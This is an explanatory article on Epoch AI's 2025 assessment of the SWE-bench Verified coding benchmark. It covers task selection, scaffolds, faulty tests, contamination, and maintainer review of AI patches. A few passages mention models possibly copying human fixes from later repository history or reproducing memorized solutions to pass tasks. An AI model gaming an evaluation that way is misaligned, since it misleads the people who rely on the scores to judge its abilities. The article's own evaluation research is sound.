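# Epoch AI's 2025 assessment of what SWE-bench Verified measures

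## How SWE-bench Verified works and what Epoch AI concluded

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that AI developers use to measure how well language models repair software. It contains 500 bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model gets the project's code from before anyone fixed the problem and has to write the fix. A score of 70% means that the model's fixes passed the tests on 350 of the 500 tasks.

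OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the academics who had built its larger predecessor, SWE-bench. On 13 June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs its own benchmarks, published an assessment of what the scores mean. It concluded that the benchmark mostly measures the ability to make small, well-described fixes in code that models have probably already seen.

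### One task from start to finish

Programmers keep an open-source project's code in a repository, a folder of text files with a public history, usually on the website GitHub. A user who finds a problem files an issue, which is a public note describing it. Somebody then writes a patch, a list of lines to delete and add, and opens a pull request to propose adding it to the project. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes in, either merges the patch or rejects it. Most serious projects also keep automated tests, short programs that run one piece of the software and check the result, for example that logging in with a wrong password fails. These tests appeal to people who build benchmarks because a computer can run thousands of them without anyone reading the code.

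The task labelled django__django-11451 comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The developer Aymeric Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported some wasted work in the function that logs users in. A Django site can offer several ways of logging in. When someone supplies credentials for one of the others, Django's standard login function may receive no username and no password; Python's word for such a missing value is `None`. The function carried on regardless. It searched the database for a user without a name, who cannot exist, and then ran the password hasher, a slow piece of code that scrambles passwords. Augustin filed the issue on 8 June 2019 under "Cleanup/optimization" and suggested a remedy:

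```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

This code stops here if either is missing. Augustin had a patch ready the same day, and a maintainer merged it on 10 June. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the same two lines as the gold patch, the human-written change that originally resolved the issue.

A model that attempts this task gets the text of the issue, including the suggestion, and a copy of Django from just before the merge. It does not get the pull request, the gold patch or the tests. The model has to find the right place to make the change, and *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its copies of Django average about 407,000 lines. Here the search is short because the title of the issue names the function. Augustin had also explained in the issue why the one delicate question,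 whether the shortcut would let an attacker learn something from how long a login takes, would not matter. The model mostly has to put two lines in the correct spot.

Two groups of hidden tests then check whether it has done so. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. The test that matches this issue appears in Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release. It attempts to log in with no credentials, with only a username, and with only a password, and passes only if none of these attempts queries the database or runs the hasher. A model that followed the issue's title and checked only for a missing username would fail, because the attempt with only a username would still query the database.

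The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, and they are meant to catch changes that break existing behavior. One test in the same file logs in a user whose account has an email address in place of a username. For these accounts the username arrives empty, and the first step of the login function fills it in from the email field. If a model wrote the right two lines but put them above that step, these users would be locked out and the test would fail. Another test checks that the hasher runs exactly once whether or not a username exists, so that nobody can find out who has an account by timing the reply.

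As Jimenez and colleagues describe it, the evaluation software restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. There is no partial credit, and a patch that the software cannot apply scores zero. Any patch that produces the right behaviour is accepted, even if it is badly written or differs from the gold patch, because no person reviews it. The median task in the original SWE-bench has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In SWE-bench Verified, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points of the final score.

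### From 93,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built the original SWE-bench with very little manual review. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 widely used Python projects, then kept those that a maintainer had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. That left 11,407 candidates. They ran each candidate's tests with and without the gold patch, and threw out tasks where the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing.

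They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the gold patch. The name of a new function is usually arbitrary, so a model or person working from the issue alone can't guess it. After all the filtering, 2,294 tasks remained. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them using files selected by a keyword search.

Flawed tasks caused some of those failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings and ends by asking whether the reporter has missed something. The hidden test requires the function to warn, in one exact wording, that the setting will be removed. The developers settled on that wording while discussing the pull request, so a model that sees only the issue has almost no chance of producing it.

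To weed out such cases, OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. Three developers reviewed each task separately. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked them to picture an engineer who has the issue text but has not seen the original solution. Each reviewer rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how badly underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer.

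OpenAI excluded a task if any one of the three reviewers gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale or flagged another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. After accounting for overlaps and other problems, OpenAI discarded 68.3%, which left roughly 540. To get down to 500, it kept as many of the tasks with estimates above one hour as it could and drew the rest at random. OpenAI conceded that the filter had probably removed some good tasks, and accepted this in exchange for more confidence in the ones that stayed.

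GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with its best open-source scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it edit and run code). Some of that increase comes from an easier mix of tasks, since fewer than 10% of the new set were estimated to take more than an hour, against about 22% of the original. But OpenAI found that scores averaged over several scaffolds also rose within each band of difficulty, which the removal of impossible tasks would explain better than an easier mix alone.

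### Why the score mattered in 2025

OpenAI says the benchmark became a standard figure in announcements of new frontier models. The SWE-bench website also publicly ranks entries, from a bare model in a simple loop to elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them. A company could therefore claim first place with one score, and readers could, at least in principle, compare that score with all the others.

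OpenAI had a second use for it. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy under which the company tracks whether its models are acquiring dangerous abilities. One of the categories at the time was model autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level in that category. This explains why a developer would pay 93 people to clean up somebody else's benchmark. For a product launch, a test that understates a model's ability is merely annoying, whereas for a risk assessment it can hide the thing the assessors are looking for. OpenAI did say that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of that risk level and needed other evaluations beside it. (It stopped reporting the score in February 2026, citing faulty tests and memorized solutions.)

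Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was among the industry figures predicting that AI would largely automate coding by the end of 2025. Epoch's assessment opens with this prediction, which rising scores on real bug reports seemed to support.

### Epoch AI's report

Epoch AI published *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), a report by two graduate students. Florian Brand was working on language model evaluations at Trier University, and Jean-Stanislas Denain was studying the interpretability and robustness of neural networks at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the report is a close reading of the dataset. Brand and Denain counted how many tasks come from each project, checked how old the issues are, and reused time estimates from OpenAI's reviewers. They also found 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the public leaderboard had solved,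 and manually reviewed 40 of them for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

They also drew on Epoch's own runs of the benchmark, which used tools from an open-source scaffold called SWE-agent. Those runs showed that some models often could not call the tools at all, which published scores do not reveal. Such attempts counted as failures whatever the model knew about the bug. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", states that Epoch scores models only on the 484 of 500 tasks it could validate on its own infrastructure, which matters when comparing scores.

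Despite their criticisms, Brand and Denain called SWE-bench Verified one of the best public tests of AI coding agents. They compared it with benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot, in which a model solves a self-contained puzzle from scratch, much as in a job interview. In SWE-bench Verified, real users wrote the problem descriptions, and the model has to use tools to navigate a large codebase before it can change anything. Brand and Denain also counted in its favour that humans had reviewed the benchmark and that maintainers had accepted every gold patch. Some issues, like Augustin's, suggest a fix, but they did not consider this a defect because real bug reports often do the same.

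Their main takeaways were these:

- SWE-bench Verified tests real agentic coding skills, the kind that a model needs inside programming tools such as Cursor or Claude Code.
- Most of the tasks are fairly simple, and a human engineer would need less than an hour for them.
- The risk of contamination (the presence of the tasks or their solutions in a model's training data) is high, and results may not carry over to private code.
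- The scaffold determines the score as much as the model's raw ability does.
- Saturation, the point where the best scores approach the ceiling, would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own.

The report wrongly describes the original SWE-bench as a "1600-sample" dataset. The original has 2,294 tasks, and the report's figure probably comes from the 1,699 that OpenAI's reviewers examined. The error doesn't affect the report's argument, and the statement that the review removed over two-thirds of the tasks is correct for those 1,699.

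Some of the takeaways have stronger evidence than others. The takeaway about simple tasks rests on time estimates that OpenAI published, so anyone can recount them. The takeaway about scaffolds rests on a few pairs of scores, most of which other people had reported. Brand and Denain based their argument about contamination on the fact that the code and issues had been public for years, but they did not test whether any model could recite a fix. Their statement about saturation was conditional, and at the time none of the five leading systems had solved the remaining 17% of the tasks.

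## The work the tasks test, and the effect of the software around the model

### How small the tasks are

OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, and one to four hours for 8%. They expected only three of the 500 tasks to take longer.

These are guesses, so Brand and Denain compared them with the length of the gold patches. Patches change an average of 5 lines in the group with the shortest estimated times, 14 in the next group, and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group. Other counts are similar. The programmer Raykar reports a mean of 11 lines per solution and a median of 4 in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, looked at 95 of the tasks for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be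 merged into main* (2026) and found an average of about 17 lines. The pull requests in an earlier METR study averaged over 500 lines.

Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) 4%. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis in which the average fix touches fewer than two functions.

METR timed engineers on six of the tasks and concluded that the reviewers' time estimates were too optimistic. The four tasks rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The last two would fall outside the roughly 90% of tasks that Brand and Denain describe as less than an hour's work.

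Six tasks are too few to settle this, as Brand and Denain point out. Even if METR picked the four short ones at random, two overruns out of four would be consistent with a true overrun rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The reviewers also assumed an engineer who already knew the codebase, and METR's engineers may not have known it. A newcomer to Django could easily spend an hour finding a function that a regular contributor would open at once.

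The ranking of the groups looks more reliable than the times assigned to them, because models solve a smaller share of the tasks in groups with longer estimates. Vals AI, a company that tests models, breaks down its results by time estimate on its *SWE-bench* page (2026). GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks in the shortest group, 65% in the next and 26% in the one-to-four-hour group. By September 2026 this decline had almost disappeared for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 solved 98%, 97% and 90% in the same three groups.

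### What the selection rules leave out

The mix of tasks follows from the rule that each one had to come from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Unlike redesigns that take months and touch dozens of issues, small, isolated bugs fit this rule well, because somebody can write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

OpenAI's review then shifted the mix further toward short tasks, probably because issues that require bigger changes are more likely to omit needed details. Brand and Denain note that the review also removed issues that a person with more context might have solved.

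Engineers do a lot of work that would not pass these filters. Someone may ask for a feature in two vague sentences, and the engineer has to work out what they want, decide how the feature should fit into the existing software, and sometimes talk them out of it. Raykar thinks the most valuable part of the job is working out a good specification with the people who own the product, turning it into useful interfaces, and writing code that stays secure and maintainable.

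Longer tasks alone would not fix this. Solutions in SWE-bench Pro, a successor from Scale AI, average 107 lines and usually span about four files. But Scale AI had people rewrite the task descriptions so that they left no information out. In one task that Raykar reproduces, about fixing email validation on a forum, the description lists which functions to add, what they should return and what to do when a key is missing. The patch is much longer than Augustin's two lines, but a model has to make fewer decisions about what the software should do than the patch's length suggests.

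### Twelve projects and old code

Django supplies nearly half of the tasks. Django, sympy (symbolic mathematics), Sphinx (documentation), Matplotlib (charts) and scikit-learn together supply over 80%. The five smallest projects contribute about 8%, so a model could fail all their tasks and still score about 92%. The selection of tasks for SWE-bench Verified worsened this imbalance, since Django's share of the original SWE-bench was 37%, according to a count by Epoch AI.

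All of this is code that other programmers build on. Raykar points out that the benchmark includes the framework for building websites but no web applications. An engineer at a bank or a shop mostly works on such applications, in a private codebase.

Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were 12 years old when Brand and Denain wrote. The makers of SWE-bench collected the data in October 2023 and have not updated it since, so newer practices, such as annotating functions with the types of value they expect, are rare. One Django issue from 2019 concerns the move from Python 2 to Python 3, which most users finished long ago.

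The age of the issues probably matters less for the skill being measured than it seems. Brand and Denain looked at a few of the old issues and found that the fixes use features that still work in current Python. Many companies also run software long after its support has ended.

### Issues that suggest their own fix

Augustin's Django issue contained the fix almost word for word. Aleithan and colleagues, who analyzed SWE-bench in 2024, call this solution leakage and regard it as a flaw. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that they found the solution in the issue text or the comments below it for 32.67% of successful patches.

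Anyone who accepts this view has to discount the score. If the same rate held for a model that scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only about 47% of the tasks without being shown the answer. This is the harshest reading, because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked task without the hint. The rate also counts solutions in the comments, but models receive only an issue's title and body, according to Brand and Denain's description of the benchmark.

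Brand and Denain see suggested fixes as a normal part of bug reports and point out that many open-source projects ask for one in their bug report form. On this view, a score of 70% doesn't need to be lowered to account for suggested fixes, because it is the share of bug reports that the model can resolve as users submit them.

This seems right for open-source libraries, where the people who report bugs are often programmers who have already read the code. It is much less convincing when someone uses the score to predict how a model will handle complaints from customers who have never seen the code. It is reasonable to lower the score somewhat for that purpose, although the one-third figure from Aleithan and colleagues is only a rough guide to how much.

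A fix suggested in an issue does not always help. In one sympy task, the patch that the maintainers merged differs slightly from the one that the issue proposes. Another issue, which Brand and Denain list among the unclear descriptions, recommends a type of warning that the merged patch did not use. Separate scores for issues with and without a suggested fix would be useful to both sides.

### What a scaffold does

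A language model produces text, and a scaffold turns that text into actions. On the Django task, the scaffold first sends the model the issue, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model might reply with a command to search the code for the login function. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The model then requests a file, edits it, perhaps runs some tests, and reports that it has finished. The scaffold also controls how much of a file is shown, what happens when a command fails, and when the run stops.

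Scaffold designs differ a lot. SWE-agent has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editing tool that checks for syntax errors. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with fixed stages in which the model finds the faulty code, repairs it, and checks the repair. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic kept its scaffold minimal to leave as much control as possible to the model, but noted that startups had greatly improved results by optimizing the software around the same model.

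Some scaffolds also let the model try several times and then choose one of the patches. In Anthropic's launch chart for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as transcribed by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, running attempts in parallel raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.2% to 82.0%. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score because parallel attempts cost more and most people who use a coding tool see only one attempt.

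### Does the scaffold matter as much as the model?

Brand and Denain gave three examples to support their claim that the scaffold matters as much as the model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.
- GPT-4o rose from 23% with SWE-agent to 33.2% with Agentless.
- DeepSeek R1-0528 got 33% with Epoch's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless.

The last gap, of 24.6 points, is larger than the "up to 20%" in Epoch's main text and is the hardest to interpret. Different organizations ran the two tests, and if DeepSeek's model was one of those that struggled to call Epoch's tools, its 33% score partly reflects a mismatch between the model and those tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain is about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's gain from parallel attempts, so better tools may not explain it.

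The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores for the same models on different scaffolds, and Vals AI has tested a few newer models on more than one scaffold. The first four rows below come from the survey and the last two from Vals AI.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
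| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7% (developer's own) | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7% (developer's own) | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (developer's own) | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% (Factory) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 2.8 |

These are not controlled experiments, because reasoning settings and the number of retries vary between rows and sometimes within them. The survey also gives a 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its lowest entry is dated June 2024 and most likely belongs to an earlier version of the model. Without that entry, the range is under 5 points.

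With those reservations, the gaps have mostly shrunk as models improved, partly because a model near 90% has little room to gain. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* fits this trend. It reports that switching scaffolds makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models are more sensitive. A strong model can presumably navigate a codebase with only a command line, while a weaker one benefits from a tool that catches its syntax errors.

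The differences between models on one scaffold are much larger. With mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI's results range from 7.8% for Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. That range is a little unfair to Brand and Denain, since it includes some weak models and more than a year of progress after their report. But scores also differ more between successive models from one company than between most scaffolds. In the survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2% with the same version of SWE-agent.

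So the claim is too strong as a general statement, but it holds up better for models of similar ability, where people look most closely at rankings. In Vals AI's table, 36 models scored at least 70% but less than 80% with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 ranks 19th with that scaffold, 37th with OpenAI's own Codex and 41st with Factory, a commercial coding agent. Codex took about a quarter of the time mini-SWE-agent did and cost half as much, so its lower score may partly reflect less effort. The choice of scaffold can easily decide which of two neighbouring models in such a table ranks higher.

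Two 2026 papers help explain why the effect is sometimes huge and sometimes negligible. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks under two configurations of one scaffold. The first kept the whole conversation and stopped when it outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model kept repeating itself.

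With a small window of 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the first configuration solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With 262,144 tokens, the results were close. The first configuration often filled the small window before finishing a patch, which made the same model look far less capable than it was. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because Lewis tuned the scaffold partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, and the gain in solved tasks is not statistically significant in a stricter analysis by project. Three other models also did better with the second configuration in the small window.

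*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the opposite kind of result. Six Qwen models, all run on one scaffold, scored within about 2 points of their published figures, while scores across the models ranged from 51% to 76%. This suggests that competent scaffolds give similar results, but two reasonable setups can still differ by 6 points. Qwen3.6 27B, one of the six, scored 76.2% in the paper and 70.0% when Vals AI tested it with mini-SWE-agent.

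### Epoch's rebuilt evaluation

Epoch ran into the same problem with its own scores. Its earlier setup, which used tools from SWE-agent, allowed 300,000 tokens per task in the runs that Epoch described in an engineering post. The whole conversation counted toward that limit again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the total is about 1,000 × n² tokens after n steps and reaches the limit at step 17. A full run of 500 tasks used 100 to 150 million tokens, or an average of 200,000 to 300,000 per task. With the average so close to the limit, many attempts probably ended because the model ran out of tokens.

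On 12 February 2026 Epoch replaced the scaffold, the environments and the limits, and re-tested key models. According to Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a model now works in a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. It can use up to 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of conversation that it has already read. In the example above, that would last about 140 steps. Epoch says that models hardly ever reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

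The 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out make little difference to the score. Without them, GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%, and even a model that solved all the other 484 tasks and none of the 16 would gain only 3.2 points.

Epoch also blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue. At the time of its earlier engineering post, Epoch had left that history in place so that its copies would match the originals. The post warned that a model might look up the later version of the code and copy the human fix, but described this as unlikely at the time and more of a risk with future models.

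Epoch reports in its change log that performance improved "significantly" but gives no numbers. METR's 2026 study used Epoch's older runs, which allows a rough comparison. In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 of METR's 95 tasks, or 66%, and METR found that pass rates on these tasks were close to those on the whole benchmark. The same model now scores 71% in the comparison table on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. That suggests a gain of around 5 points, although a sample of 95 tasks could be off by more than that. Deleting the later history can only have lowered scores, so the gain must come from the other changes. Epoch made them all at once, so the effect of the tools can't be separated from that of the larger allowance.

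The rebuild seems to have brought Epoch's results into line with those of other testers. Epoch now reports 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and Vals AI reports 76.4% with mini-SWE-agent. The survey lists 77.6% with OpenHands, a much more elaborate open-source scaffold. Anthropic's figure is still 3 to 5 points higher than these.

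## How reliable the grading is

A patch adds 0.2 percentage points to a model's score if it passes the hidden tests, and no person reviews it. The score can understate a model's ability when the tests reject a correct patch, or overstate it when they accept one that doesn't fix the problem or that breaks something else. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid, meaning that their descriptions or tests are so faulty that a correct fix can fail. They did not try to measure how many wrong fixes pass.

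### Correct fixes that fail

Brand and Denain reviewed 40 unsolved tasks and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If the same share holds for all 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries solved, about 30 tasks are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. (Their extrapolation counts 80 unsolved tasks instead of 85, which gives 28 invalid tasks and also rounds to 6%.) When they also applied the 35% rate to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved, the total rose to 10%.

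Epoch AI deliberately judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound. For example, one issue reports a failure with negative hours, but its tests also check negative minutes. Epoch AI counted that task as invalid, although a careful programmer would probably have fixed both. Applying the 35% to tasks that somebody had solved also raises the estimate, since those tasks are less likely to be impossible. On the other hand, the method assumes that any task that three or more entries solved has nothing wrong with it, which could make the estimate too low. The sample is also small. Even if Epoch AI picked the 40 tasks at random, anywhere from about 22 to 40 of the 85 could be invalid.

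The audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found far more. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. That is 16.4% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit.

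In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. In pylint-4551, for example, the model must change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams show the type of each value. The developer who solved it wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue never mentions that name. A model can therefore produce correct diagrams and still fail with an import error. SWE-bench was built with a filter meant to remove tasks of this kind, but this one passed both that filter and OpenAI's review in 2024.

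In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. The pull request behind sympy-18199 resolved three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description includes only one of them, that the function misses a root of zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had assorted problems.

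Most of the gap between 10% and 16.4% seems to come from differences in reviewing. Brand and Denain's 10% implies that about 140 tasks had been solved by at most two of the five entries, so their pool was about as large as OpenAI's. But they rejected 35% of the tasks they read, while OpenAI's engineers rejected 59%. Their lower rate is surprising because they read only the tasks that all five entries had failed, where invalid tasks should be most common. The most likely explanation is that six engineers notice more than two graduate students, especially when the fault is a mismatch between an issue and a long pull request.

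OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro in which the results also depended on who reviewed the tasks. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 27.4%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is probably the better guide for the 138 tasks it covers, and Brand and Denain's upper bound was too low. Epoch's SWE-bench Verified page still gives the 5% to 10% estimate.

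Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared the issue with its pull request by hand for all 500 tasks and found mismatches in 68. These include 14 of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard entries had solved. However, in 30 of the 68, the fault was a buggy or incomplete gold patch, which doesn't always stop a correct fix from passing.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models read each task's issue and tests and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged 117 tasks. In one of these, django-16667, the issue describes a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year, but the tests require the field to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. On tasks where the answer was already known, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for both error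 rates barely changes the total, but the tasks with known answers were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

| Source | Tasks examined | Judged faulty | Share of all 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brand and Denain | 40 | 14 | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
| *PAIChecker* | 500 | 68 | 13.6% |
| OpenAI | 138 | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | 117 | 23% |

Models can solve some faulty tasks. If the 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, but Claude Opus 5 has scored 97.0% in Vals AI's tests. A model can guess what the tests require, infer it from similar code in the project, or reproduce the original fix from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of memorization.

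Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks to find out how many correct patches the strict tests had rejected. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries, and 61% passed. They also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, because looser tests let more patches pass even when the original tests weren't too strict. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, the median top-30 entry would gain 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound because some of the loosened tests would also accept wrong answers.

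A 2026 METR study suggests that few of the patches the tests reject are valid. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. By contrast, Aggarwal and Hu's figures imply that a typical top entry fails about 127 tasks, and that the tests could be at fault for up to 45 of those failures, or about a third.

METR's number is weaker evidence than it looks. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 27 issues would be too small to rule out a rate as high as 18%. The maintainers also judged whether they would merge a patch, which is a stricter standard than whether it works. They rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged years earlier. A working patch that failed the tests because of a function name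 could easily have failed their review too, for an unrelated reason.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Brand and Denain warned that scores might be too high because a patch might pass the tests and still introduce new bugs. They cited *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which examined 877 passing patches from three systems that scored between 53% and 62%.

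The grading misses some faulty patches partly because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore break another part of the project undetected. When Wang and his co-authors ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. This lowered the three systems' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

They then looked for errors that even the full set of tests would miss. An AI model wrote new tests designed to give different results for a system's patch and the gold patch, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference doesn't prove a patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because it was unclear from the issue what the software should do where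 the two patches differed.

One of the wrong patches was for sympy-22714. Under a certain setting, sympy rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was in use, so sympy accepted ordinary points but also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates scores by 6.4 points (6.2 in the abstract). The 11% includes only patches that are certainly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

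Researchers trying to write better tests have found very different numbers of tasks with insufficient tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found only 26 among the 500 tasks. It also found that the program that reads the test results sometimes misread them, for instance by mistaking a line of description for the name of a test. Together, the weak tests and the misreadings had let 169 wrong patches pass.

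Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), a team with some of the same members, used a stronger model and a more aggressive method in *SWE-ABS*. They had GPT-5 invent plausible but wrong patches and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and the leader's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The team examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

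Some of that drop may come from new tests that are too strict. The team found and corrected such tests in 53 tasks, but the example it showcases is debatable. In django-10973, Django has to give a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that is a number instead of text, and 25 patches that had passed the original test fail it. The gold patch converts the password to text, but the issue, at least as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention such passwords, so OpenAI's auditors might have objected that the test checks unstated behaviour.

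Brand and Denain anticipated this, noting that adding tests only the gold patch can pass would make a task harder or even impossible. When an issue leaves details open, stricter tests will reject more correct fixes and looser tests will accept more wrong ones. The 51 undecided patches suggest that issues often leave details open, and that for many of these patches the issue alone doesn't determine whether the fix is correct.

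The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the average score. For top-30 entries, loosening the tests would raise scores by up to about 9 points and tightening them would lower scores by about 15, though both figures are probably too high. The errors don't cancel out in the rankings. The tighter tests changed the position of all 30 entries and moved the leader to fifth place, and the looser ones would move 28 of the 30. A lead of a point or two on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one system writes more correct patches than another.

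### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Even if a patch passes every test, a real project will accept it only if a maintainer is willing to look after the code for years. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. METR took the patches from Epoch's older runs of five models: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

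The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they stood at the time of each issue. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI. It asked them to accept each patch or request changes, as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 of the gold patches, of which they accepted 68%. METR treated this as the best result anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so after the adjustment, maintainers would have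 merged fixes for roughly 32%.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 54%, which would make the gap about 17 points, or as high as 80%, which would make it about 30. The gap also varies by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The gap is large in every version of the analysis, and correcting for the few valid patches that the tests had rejected made little difference.

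The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- The patch did not properly solve the problem.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

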